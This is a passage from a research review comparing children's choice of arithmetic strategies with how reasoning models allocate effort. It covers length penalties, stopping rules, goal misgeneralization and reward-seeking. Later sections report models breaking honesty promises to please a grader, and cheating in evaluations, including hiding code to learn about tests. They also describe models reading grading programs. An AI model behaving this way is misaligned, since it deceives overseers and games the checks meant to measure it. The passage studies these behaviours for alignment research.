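$\Delta$ is the difference in reward within the pair, and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest difference for that request. This filtering is called rejection sampling. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a pair whose difference is 0.1 below the largest is kept 37% of the time, and one 0.3 below is kept 5% of the time. When some responses to a request are wrong, nearly all the kept pairs contrast a right answer with a wrong one. When all are right, the pairs contrast short reasoning with long, so the model learns to be brief mainly on requests it already answers correctly.

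The trained model chose the right tool and settings 89.2% of the time, wrote 88 tokens on average and reasoned on only 6.1% of requests. When Ge and colleagues removed the term in the training objective that directly raises the probability of the preferred response, the model went back to reasoning on every request, its responses averaged 452 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 63.8%. One likely reason is that the remaining objective rewards only the gap in probability between the two responses in a pair. Training can widen that gap by making the rejected response less likely, without making the preferred one likely.

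The 6.1% doesn't show that the model thinks on the right requests. Switching off thinking in the original model lowered accuracy substantially, but that model hadn't been trained to answer directly. A better test would run the trained model on every request twice, forcing it to answer directly the first time and to think the second. If it also scored 89% when answering directly, it would have learned to answer without thinking rather than to choose when to think.

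### Stopping rules

Developers can also leave the model as it is and control when its reasoning ends. Guan and colleagues also calculated the best possible result for a token limit on each question, which falls between the two kinds of choice described in the previous section. All three results assume that someone already knew how every choice would turn out. Full reasoning was right 72.3% of the time:

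| Rule | Share of tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between no reasoning and full reasoning for each question | 71.4% | 73% |
| Set a token limit for each question | 35.0% | 76% |
| Choose a stopping point for each response | 14.2% | 81% |

The order of the three was certain in advance, because a token limit can be zero or unlimited, and separate stopping points can reproduce any limit. More freedom also gives more chances to pick a cut that scored well by luck. But separate stopping points could bring a real benefit, because the share of tokens after the best cut differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two responses by the same model to the same question.

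Guan and colleagues then tested one published method of each kind. ThinkSwitcher predicts whether a question will benefit from long reasoning, and Predictive Scheduling predicts how large a reasoning budget it needs. ThinkBrake decides whether to end the reasoning at each permitted stopping point as the model writes, based on the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens. All three fell short of the best possible results for their kind. The token counts leave out the computation needed to make these predictions, so the real savings would be somewhat smaller.

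### How these methods resemble the children's models

The closest match is between a length penalty and Lieder and Griffiths's model of strategy choice. They have the same mathematical form, since both subtract time multiplied by a weight from the value of the result. Speed also matters in Siegler's programs, but they have no explicit weight for time.

The penalties in *Ada-RS* and *Apriel-Reasoner* depart from this model because they weigh time more heavily on easy problems. For a child, a second spent on 2+1 is no greater a loss than a second spent on 8+6. These penalties are better understood as a way to protect useful reasoning during training than as an estimate of what time is worth.

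Original GRPO divides by answer length, so it discourages a long wrong answer less than a short one. Siegler's programs have no counterpart to this, since a strategy that is slow and often wrong has the worst record of all in them.

A rule like ThinkBrake's has the same form as the confidence criterion in Siegler and Shrager's program. Both compare a number with a threshold, answer if the number is high enough, and otherwise keep working. The program makes this comparison when it retrieves an answer, while ThinkBrake repeats it as the reasoning continues. The program's number is the strength of a particular answer, but the probability that a model will stop writing needn't reflect how likely its answer is to be right.

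The choice made by models trained with Ada-RS resembles a choice between retrieving and counting mostly in name. Training includes no step where the model produces a candidate answer and compares its strength with a criterion. Before it writes any answer, the model decides whether to think. This is more like what adults did in Schunn and Reder's experiment, where they chose between remembering and calculating by how familiar a problem looked. A direct answer isn't necessarily retrieved either, since Claude's one-word answer to 36+59 came from two pathways that computed the sum.

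## Studies that give people and models the same problems

So far, most comparisons have used separate experiments on children and models. Giving both the same problems is a stronger test, but the results can match in several ways. People and models might find the same problems hard, choose the same strategies for them, or change in the same way as they learn. One of these similarities doesn't imply the others, since children who use different strategies can find the same problems hard. A child who always counts from one takes longer on 5+4 than on 5+1, and so does a child who always uses the min strategy.

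### Which problems take longer

Andrea de Varda and colleagues' 2025 paper, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compares people's response times with the number of tokens in models' reasoning on seven kinds of problem. MIT News reports in *The cost of thinking* that arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models, and ARC puzzles took the most. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

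Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the main correlations between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and people's times. Among problems of the same kind, the correlation averaged 0.57, which means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in people's times. Across the averages for the seven kinds, it was 0.97, but this is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only seven points.

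Part of any such match could come from reading, since a longer problem takes people longer to read and gives a model more to restate. If $x$ is people's time, $y$ the number of tokens and $z$ the length of the problem, the correlation that remains after removing the effect of length is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), where people and models chose between possible explanations, problem length had a correlation of 0.67 with people's times. If length were correlated equally strongly with models' token counts, controlling for it would reduce a correlation of 0.57 between times and tokens to 0.22. When the researchers did control for length, the match between times and tokens was still highly significant for gpt-oss-120b, so reading can't explain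 all of it.

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) also found a match between people's response times and models' token counts on dilemmas about which online posts to remove. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found no general match, although o4-mini wrote more on items that took people longer. Perhaps times and token counts correlate mainly on tasks that people also solve in steps.

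### The dispute over what the match means

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied how much gpt-oss-120b reasoned, from none to high effort. Its accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. On 12 sums, it wrote about as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers, while people took longer with two digits. Vankov and colleagues suspect that the models' training data paired harder problems with longer worked examples, and that the models reproduce those lengths.

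The first result suggests that much of the reasoning was unnecessary, which fits the measurements of overthinking. The correlation can still be meaningful, because a person who needlessly rechecks every sum will spend longer on the harder ones.

There is also some evidence against the explanation from training data. Hu and a different group of colleagues had compared models trained by RLVR with "student" models trained to imitate their worked solutions. The correlation with people's times averaged 0.64 for the RLVR models and 0.34 for the students. If copying the length of worked examples were enough, the students should have done about as well. (Students are often smaller models, which could also explain some of the gap.)

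Hu and Wang then studied arithmetic more closely with 168 problems and two gpt-oss models. They compared harder and easier versions, such as sums with and without carrying, at three effort settings. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder version. People were clearly slower on sums with carrying when the numbers appeared as digits but not when they appeared as words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern. The 12 sums that Vankov and colleagues used were probably too few to reveal a small difference.

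However, the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic, so the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons made three times. This also weakens Hu and Wang's main conclusion, that the match with people stays the same at every effort setting, because the match would not be expected to change much if the responses didn't. Researchers who use effort settings as no-choice conditions should first check that the settings impose different amounts of reasoning.

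### People stop and models continue

People and models can agree about which problems are hard and still respond differently to difficulty. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data from de Varda's study and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The main analysis used ARC puzzles and this equation:

$$\log t_i = \alpha + \beta c_i + \beta_{\text{LRM}}\, c_i L_i + \delta_{\text{agent}} + \gamma_{\text{item}} + \varepsilon_i$$

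Here $t_i$ is the time or number of tokens that attempt $i$ took, $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L_i$ is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. $\gamma_{\text{item}}$ accounts for how long each puzzle generally takes, and $\delta_{\text{agent}}$ accounts for differences between solvers, including the difference between seconds and tokens. $\beta$ measures how the time people take differs between right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle, and $\beta_{\text{LRM}}$ measures how much that difference changes for models.

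In an analysis of people alone, right attempts lasted about 27% longer than wrong ones ($\beta = 0.24$). For models, wrong attempts were longer ($\beta_{\text{LRM}} = -0.66$). Unless the analysis adjusts for each puzzle's difficulty, people's right and wrong attempts seem to take about equally long.

Some people apparently gave up early. People typically made 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of their failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Stopping saves a person time, whereas plain RLVR doesn't reward a model for stopping early. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning stage, also wrote more when it got relational problems wrong.

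Wang had only one scored attempt per model on each puzzle, so the analysis can't compare a model's successes and failures on the same puzzle. Hassid and colleagues made that comparison for competition mathematics and found that the shortest responses were right most often. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that when a response runs long, the model is often failing to solve the problem. The difference between models and people is less certain outside ARC. Wang found a similar difference for intuitive reasoning, but on relational problems each model made only five to eight errors, and the direction of the effect depended on how Wang set up the comparison.

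### Similar choices among strategies

None of these measurements identifies a strategy, and psychologists had already drawn wrong conclusions about the min strategy from solution times alone. The studies of effort also exclude, by design, most of the variety in a model's responses. Hu and Wang, for example, had the models pick the most probable token at every step, so each model gave only one response per problem.

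Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, address strategy choice more directly. They picked six tasks on which deliberation makes people do worse and tested whether written reasoning also harms models. It did on three, which were learning patterns from examples without being told the rule, recognising images, and learning categories that have exceptions. So the fact that deliberation hurts people on a task only moderately predicts that written reasoning will hurt a model.

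This design resembles the no-choice half of a choice/no-choice experiment. It shows whether reasoning or answering directly works better, but not which one a model would choose.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared what people and models do while reasoning. Participants thought aloud as they solved some of 30 problems, which ranged from story problems with a definite answer to open-ended cases. This gave 1,346 transcripts. The researchers also collected one response to each problem from each of 15 models. GPT-4.1 then scored every transcript and response for 28 elements of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Four of the average scores, adjusted for length, were:

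| | People, right answers | People, wrong answers | Models, right answers | Models, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy selection | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |

Models used nearly all the same elements as people, and most of them more densely. People showed more awareness of their situation and of their own limits. People kept track of their goals and abilities slightly more on open-ended problems than on story problems, while models did so less on the open-ended ones. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to monitor themselves mainly where training could check the answer. When people went wrong, their reasoning became much less coherent, but models' wrong responses still read well.

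The scores for strategy selection measure how much a solver visibly chooses or explores approaches. They don't record which strategy the solver used or whether it suited the problem, which this comparison needs. A child who silently switches to the min strategy on 2+23 would score zero despite choosing well. People who think aloud also leave out practised steps, so some of the difference in density may come from what they say rather than how they think. For problems without a definite answer, GPT-4.1 judged correctness against a response by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could favour answers that sound like a model's.

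Li and colleagues also gave models instructions based on the order of steps in successful responses. The most capable models improved by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, so they may have had useful procedures that they didn't choose on their own. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions, so some of the improvement may have come from help it added.

Researchers could test strategy choice directly by giving children and models the choice/no-choice test from the Flemish subtraction study. The models would get nearly everything right, so researchers would compare strategies by how many seconds they take children and how many tokens they take models.

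### Similar change during learning

In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the network behind language models, to add five-digit numbers. It learned the last digit of the answer first, because that digit never depends on a carry. Digits that need a carry came later. Progress was most erratic on chains of carries, as in 47+56, where the tens digits add up to 9 and produce a carry only because of the carry from the ones.

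Qiu and colleagues compare this with earlier findings that people learn easier parts of a task first. The similarity is real but not very informative, since no learner can use a carry correctly before it can add two digits. Columns that pass on a carry only because they received one are also rare, making up about 5% of columns when the digits are random, so the network was trained on fewer of them. The textbook studies of children had the same difficulty separating the effect of a problem's rarity from the effect of its hardness.

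The network also became more accurate when the researchers borrowed methods that help people, such as writing out a long multiplication one digit at a time. That benefit probably extends to reasoning models, which have the same basic architecture and also do some of their calculations in text. But the network learned by predicting the digits of correct solutions, in a format the researchers chose. It never tried a method, found out whether it worked and adjusted, so it can't show how reinforcement learning affects the choice of strategy. Rahman and Shrager's small network, which could either recall an answer or count, is closer to a child in that respect.

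The clearest difference in learning comes from vocabulary. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children said between the ages of 8 and 36 months. For a given child and word, Frank's model implies that the odds of saying the word at age $t$ are

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = C\,t^{\kappa}$$

where $C$ depends on the child and the word. If $\kappa$ is 1, every month of listening counts equally, and if it is higher, later months count for more. Suppose a child has an even chance of saying a word at 20 months. By 24 months, the chance is 55% if $\kappa$ is 1 and 88% if it is 11.

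Frank's estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. The corresponding figure for GPT-2 models trained on speech to children was about 1, even though the largest training set had 24 million words, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Children's memory and processing speed improve with age, and they use words they know to work out new ones.

These results don't rule out faster learning in current reasoning models. GPT-2 is small and old, and it was trained without reinforcement learning. It is also unclear whether strategies are learned the way words are. If they are, an older child should need less practice than a younger one to adopt a new strategy. Researchers could test this with a microgenetic study at two ages.

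Botos, Kumar and colleagues studied a more recent kind of model in *Human-like learning in reasoning models*. They compared people learning unfamiliar games in a brain scanner with a leading reasoning model and with agents trained by reinforcement learning. They report evidence of human-like learning in the reasoning model. This learning happens within a game, and a model can do it by using the text in its context, without changing its parameters. It is a different process from the training that changes how often a model uses each strategy.

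Of all these comparisons, only Frank's tested children. The others tested adults, who learned to add long ago.

### Differences between a child and a model

Several differences limit what findings about children can predict for models:

| | Child | Model trained by plain RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at one problem | A few, and she may remember earlier ones | Hundreds, each from the same fixed parameters |
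| Amount of practice | About 200 sums in Siegler and Jenkins's study | About 5.3 million attempts for R1-Zero |
| Earlier experience | A few procedures, taught or invented | A vast amount of other people's written working |
| Time between sessions | She may forget a new strategy or return to an old one | Nothing changes without another update |
| Instruction | Demonstrations, explanations and corrections | A reward for the final answer |
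| Cost of a slow strategy | Effort and boredom | None |
| Development | Memory and speed improve with age | The network's size stays the same |

The first difference affects what "variety" means. Variety across thirty sessions with one child reflects both her choices and her learning, whereas each set of samples in the Countdown study shows what a model might do at one point in training. Researchers also set how random the sampling is, so they partly control the variety they measure.

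Researchers could match a microgenetic study more closely by collecting one or two attempts from each of many saved versions of a model from a training run and treating the whole run as one child. They could then treat several runs with different random seeds as several children and compare how long old and new strategies overlap in each.

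## Wrong choices of strategy and misgeneralization in trained models

A child who answers 12/5 for 3/5 × 4/5 is trying to get the right answer but has picked the wrong procedure. A trained model can fail in the same way, but it can also fail because it learned to pursue something other than the right answer.

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a program that sorts a million names and comes with a few tests. The model may choose a suitable sorting method but mistype a variable, which is an execution error. It may choose a method that works for ten names but takes days for a million, which is a selection error. Or it may write code that recognises the names in the tests and prints the expected lists. If it does this because training taught it to pass tests whether or not the program works, the failure is goal misgeneralization, in which a model competently pursues a goal that matched the intended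 one only in training.

### Supplying the right method

A researcher can try to tell these failures apart by supplying a suitable method, as in the no-choice conditions of the experiments with children, and seeing whether performance recovers:

| Failure | Expected result of supplying the method |
|---|---|
| Execution error | Little change, since the model already had a suitable method |
| Selection error | Performance recovers |
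| Goal misgeneralization | The model drops the method, or uses it for the other goal |

The test works best when the model can carry out the method, because otherwise performance won't recover even if the original failure was a selection error. Zhou and Li's Countdown model could not carry out many of the solution families it had stopped using.

A model's recovery after an instruction can also be misleading. A model that aims to pass tests may follow the instruction because it expects someone to check that it did. The researcher would then have to repeat the test in a setting where following the method no longer affects the score. An instruction can also reveal both the method and the goal, as in "Sort the names by merging shorter lists, and make sure it works on any list." If the model then improved, the researcher couldn't tell which part it had needed.

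Some systems don't take instructions at all, including the game-playing agents that made goal misgeneralization a subject of research.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

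When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. It had kept its skills, so this wasn't a failure of execution. In training, moving right had brought exactly as much reward as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

One could describe this as a selection error, with the agent still after the coin and using a route that used to lead there. But a solver that was after the coin should change course when the coin is in plain view, and this agent generally didn't. Langosco and colleagues define the difference statistically. If $\tau$ is the agent's path through the game, they compare

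$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first formula gives the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over possible rewards. The second gives the path's probability under policies $d$ that aren't optimised for anything. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each possibility is beforehand. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first formula than under the second. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on the weights, and several goals may fit the same path. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, although further experiments favoured "move right".

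Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it in the test, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of a level missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they hadn't learned to ignore it completely.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the position of training coins varied only within the rightmost 20% of the level. That agent could then collect coins anywhere in the level.

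Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find cheese in the top right corner, then widened the region where the cheese could be. The agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that an agent loses very little by heading for the corner when the cheese is two squares away.

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal for part of training before it learns the right one. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent was trained to reach a piece of cheese, which was in the top left corner in about a third of training episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the corner region, collecting the cheese if it could on the way. It learned to go straight to the cheese only later. If training had stopped earlier, the agent would have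 seemed to have a stable preference for the corner.

These agents resemble the children who learned fractions from unbalanced textbooks. The textbook problems with equal denominators mostly involved addition, and the coin in the agents' training levels was always at the right-hand end. In both cases, a feature that accompanied success in practice came to control the choice. However, the child's teacher has also told her what multiplication is and that she should get the right answer, while the agent had only the reward, which was the same in training whether it pursued the coin or the end of the level.

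### A hint that is usually right

An experiment with a language model is closer to the children's situation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36+22)×6. Each prompt included a hint, "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Across training runs, they varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90%.

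To measure reliance on the hint, they gave the model 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. They compared how often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer and when the hint suggested another one. These are the results for three runs at each setting:

| How often the hint was right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
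|---|---|
| No hint, 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 at each setting |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four answers to choose from, a hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information, and the models trained with it learned to ignore it. When the hint was more informative, some models came to depend on it, although they could have scored higher without it. Following a hint that is right 75% of the time earns an average of 0.75 points per question, while the models trained without hints got 99% of the questions right.

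Three runs per setting are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that runs with the same settings could end very differently by chance.

The hint-followers may be making a selection error, or they may never have learned the arithmetic. Giving them the questions without a hint would help to show which. If they scored near 99%, they would have a good strategy but be using the hint instead, like the children who knew how to multiply fractions but used a different strategy.

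### The mathematics of a spreading trait

To explain such results, Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a model, a trait is any property of a response that one can score, such as agreeing with the hint. Let $s$ be the score of a response and $\omega$ the factor by which an update changes the response's probability. The average score before the update is $\mathbb{E}[s]$, and afterwards it is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$. Because probabilities still add up to 1, the average of $\omega$ is 1, so the change in the trait is

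$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A trait therefore spreads if training makes the responses that have it more likely, whether or not the trait caused their success. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. If the scores themselves can change, as when the trait is a pattern of activity inside the model, the equation gains a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$.

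Suppose a model follows the hint on 20% of attempts and calculates on the rest. An update makes every correct response 10% more likely and makes the wrong ones less likely to compensate. With these invented figures, the share of attempts that follow the hint changes as follows:

| Hint is right | Calculation is right | Share following the hint after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 21.1% |
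| 75% | 90% | 18.2% |
| 25% | 40% | 19.6% |

Hint-following becomes more common only while the hint is more accurate than the model's own calculation, so it starts to decline if the model learns arithmetic quickly. But if hint-following spreads first, fewer and fewer attempts contain any calculation that training could improve. This may be why runs with the same hint accuracy ended so differently.

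The equation's predictions differed from the measured changes by less than 0.016 on average at every setting. The equation follows from the definitions and needs the model's probabilities both before and after the update, so the close match mainly shows that sampling can estimate the terms accurately. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the equation accounts for changes that have already happened and doesn't forecast a training run.

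Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which pressures in training make a trait more common. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring those pressures so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The aim is to find and change the pressures that spread misaligned traits.

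### Does the model follow the grader?

These researchers are most concerned about reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model has an internal representation of the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, and does what it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions.

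Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts describing a grader that prefers one behaviour and a developer or user who prefers the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. If $R$ is the rate of behaviour $f$, the gap between the copies is

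$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where $\text{logit}\,r = \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe what both the grader and the user want. When documents in early experiments described only one party's preferences, models inferred that the other probably wanted the same thing. A model that wrote code the grader's way could therefore have been trying to please the user. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would also be unreliable, because models may recognise it as a test.

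Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it broke the promise, with the gaps calculated from them:

| | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
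|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later version could keep its promise, since it did so 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. So neither poor execution nor ignorance of the honest option explains the 87%. This contrast is better evidence of a misplaced goal than a bad outcome alone would be.

It was also breaking the promise at about that rate before it read any documents, so the documents mainly changed its behaviour by persuading it that honesty was to its advantage. The earlier version became more honest after reading either set. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. Side effects like this make the individual percentages harder to interpret than the gap between them.

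The trend also appeared in neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented European law. The gap changed little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that the later versions had just learned the documents better.

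These results come from one training run of a model that is now old. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate them on OLMo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect didn't appear. The two models probably differ in size, amount of reinforcement learning and the kinds of task they trained on, and any of these could matter. So RLVR doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, and nobody has yet shown why the results differed.

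Training a model to exploit flaws in its tests seems to increase its shift towards the grader's preference. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in a version trained this way.

### What cheating rates measure

Cheating is easier to observe than a model's belief about graders. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by AISI, a British government body that tests AI models, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the cybersecurity tests, in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems. All five tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

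Models differ in how often they cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it would face. Rates from different organisations aren't comparable because they depend on how many opportunities to cheat the tasks offer and on what the evaluators can detect.

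A cheating rate also doesn't show why a model cheats. The model may have misread the rules, although The Decoder reports that the rules in AISI's tests were clear. It may cheat only after the permitted method fails, much as a child counts when she can't remember a sum. Or it may prefer whatever gets the highest score. Evaluators could distinguish the last two by giving the model a solution that follows the rules. A model that cheats only as a last resort should then stop, while one that seeks the highest score should continue wherever cheating still scores higher.

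### When varied practice helps

Practising neglected kinds of fraction problem helped the children in Oppenzato's experiment, and randomly placed coins helped the CoinRun agents. But varied training may not protect models from learning the wrong goal in general. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical essay on when reward-seeking should emerge, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

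The essay divides a model's attempts into those that reason about reward and those that don't. Let $p$ be the share that do, $S$ their average reward, and $L$ the average reward of the rest, which rely on local habits suited to each kind of task. The model's average reward is $pS + (1-p)L$. If training adjusts the log-odds $z$ of reasoning about reward, the push on $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left[pS + (1-p)L\right] = p(1-p)(S-L)$$

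This is Zhou and Li's formula for rarely used solution paths, applied to a choice between two options. Reward-seeking therefore grows when it yields more reward than the local habits do, but it grows slowly while it is rare.

In the essay's model, both kinds of attempt also improve with practice. Variety matters because a habit learned in one environment may be useless in another, while reasoning about the grader may help in all of them. Suppose developers can afford 100,000 attempts and the model reasons about reward on 1% of them:

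| Number of environments | Practice for each local habit | Practice for reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,900 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| 1,000 | 99 attempts | 1,000 attempts |

Spreading a fixed amount of training over more environments leaves less practice for each local habit, but no less for a skill that transfers perfectly. Real skills transfer imperfectly, so their advantage would be smaller. The essay finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed before it prevails over local habits.

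This result holds only if reward-seeking earns more reward on average than local habits and transfers at least as well. The essay also assumes that getting better at a task through one kind of reasoning doesn't help with the other kind, which it calls unrealistic. It proposes experiments to check the model but doesn't report any. One reader objected that the model ignores how hard a skill is to learn, and that arithmetic also transfers widely but isn't a form of reward-seeking.

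The arithmetic example points to the main weakness in the argument. Variety favours anything that works everywhere, and that may include doing what the user asked. If every grader rewards exactly that, a model that follows users' intentions gets the same reward as one that follows the grader, so $S-L$ is zero when $L$ stands for the former. Selection then favours neither, and the outcome depends on which was more common or easier to learn. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training would favour equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

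If the graders in 5% of environments reward something the user wouldn't want, a model that works out what the grader checks can earn more reward in those environments. Adding more environments with the same share of flawed graders wouldn't remove that advantage.

The children's lesson and the essay's hypothesis therefore apply to different associations. Balanced practice weakens a link between a feature and success by including cases where the feature doesn't lead to success, such as multiplying fractions with equal denominators. Varying the tasks cannot weaken the link between the grader's approval and reward, because the approval is the reward. Højmark and colleagues make the same argument for why a wider range of training tasks may fail to remove reward-seeking. Varied training should be good at removing narrow shortcuts, such as running right or copying a hint, but much less reliable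 at determining which general strategy replaces them.

An experiment could test this by training copies of a model on few or many environments, with accurate or flawed graders, and the same number of attempts for each copy. If the argument here is right, a greater variety of environments should increase reward-seeking mainly when the graders are flawed. If it increases reward-seeking just as much with accurate graders, the problem the essay describes is more general.

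### When a wrong choice becomes a goal

A trained agent can keep using a method where it no longer helps, which makes the method look like a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good method. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys gained it nothing. It might have been pursuing keys for their own sake, or still trying to open chests with a method that no longer suited the maze.

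Consistent choices are one sign of a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects they hadn't had to choose between. They tested whether each object could have a single score such that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

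If an agent picks a cross over a ring 73% of the time and a ring over a diamond 73% of the time, the formula implies that it will pick a cross over a diamond 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs, so the agents weren't choosing erratically outside their training.

But consistency isn't enough to show that a system has a goal. UMA, the simulation of children's fraction errors, chooses between two rules using a formula of the same form, yet it has only associations between rules and features of the problem.

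Persistence under new training is another sign that an agent has learned a goal. Brown and Young gave most of their agents a second stage of training with a different target, and the features of the first target kept some of their value. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. The order of training could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing. But habits also persist, as Luchins's water-jar puzzles showed in people, so a slow change under new training could indicate either a goal or a habit.

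Researchers could get stronger evidence by blocking the usual method. A solver with a stable goal should find another way to reach it, even if that takes more effort, while a solver with a habit should get stuck or do something else. For the models that learned to copy hints, researchers could move the hint into a file that the model has to open. A habit of choosing whichever letter the prompt suggests would give the model no reason to look for the file. If the model did look for it, and still did so after learning that it could solve the problems itself, "selection error" would no longer describe its behavior well.

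Højmark and colleagues report something similar in the o3 versions, which searched for the grading program and read it in up to a third of attempts on the tests designed to detect reward-seeking. Both the earlier and the later versions did this, and it could be a habit from coding tasks where reading the grader had helped. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the model tasks where the grading criteria are available only from an unfamiliar source and seeing whether it looks there.
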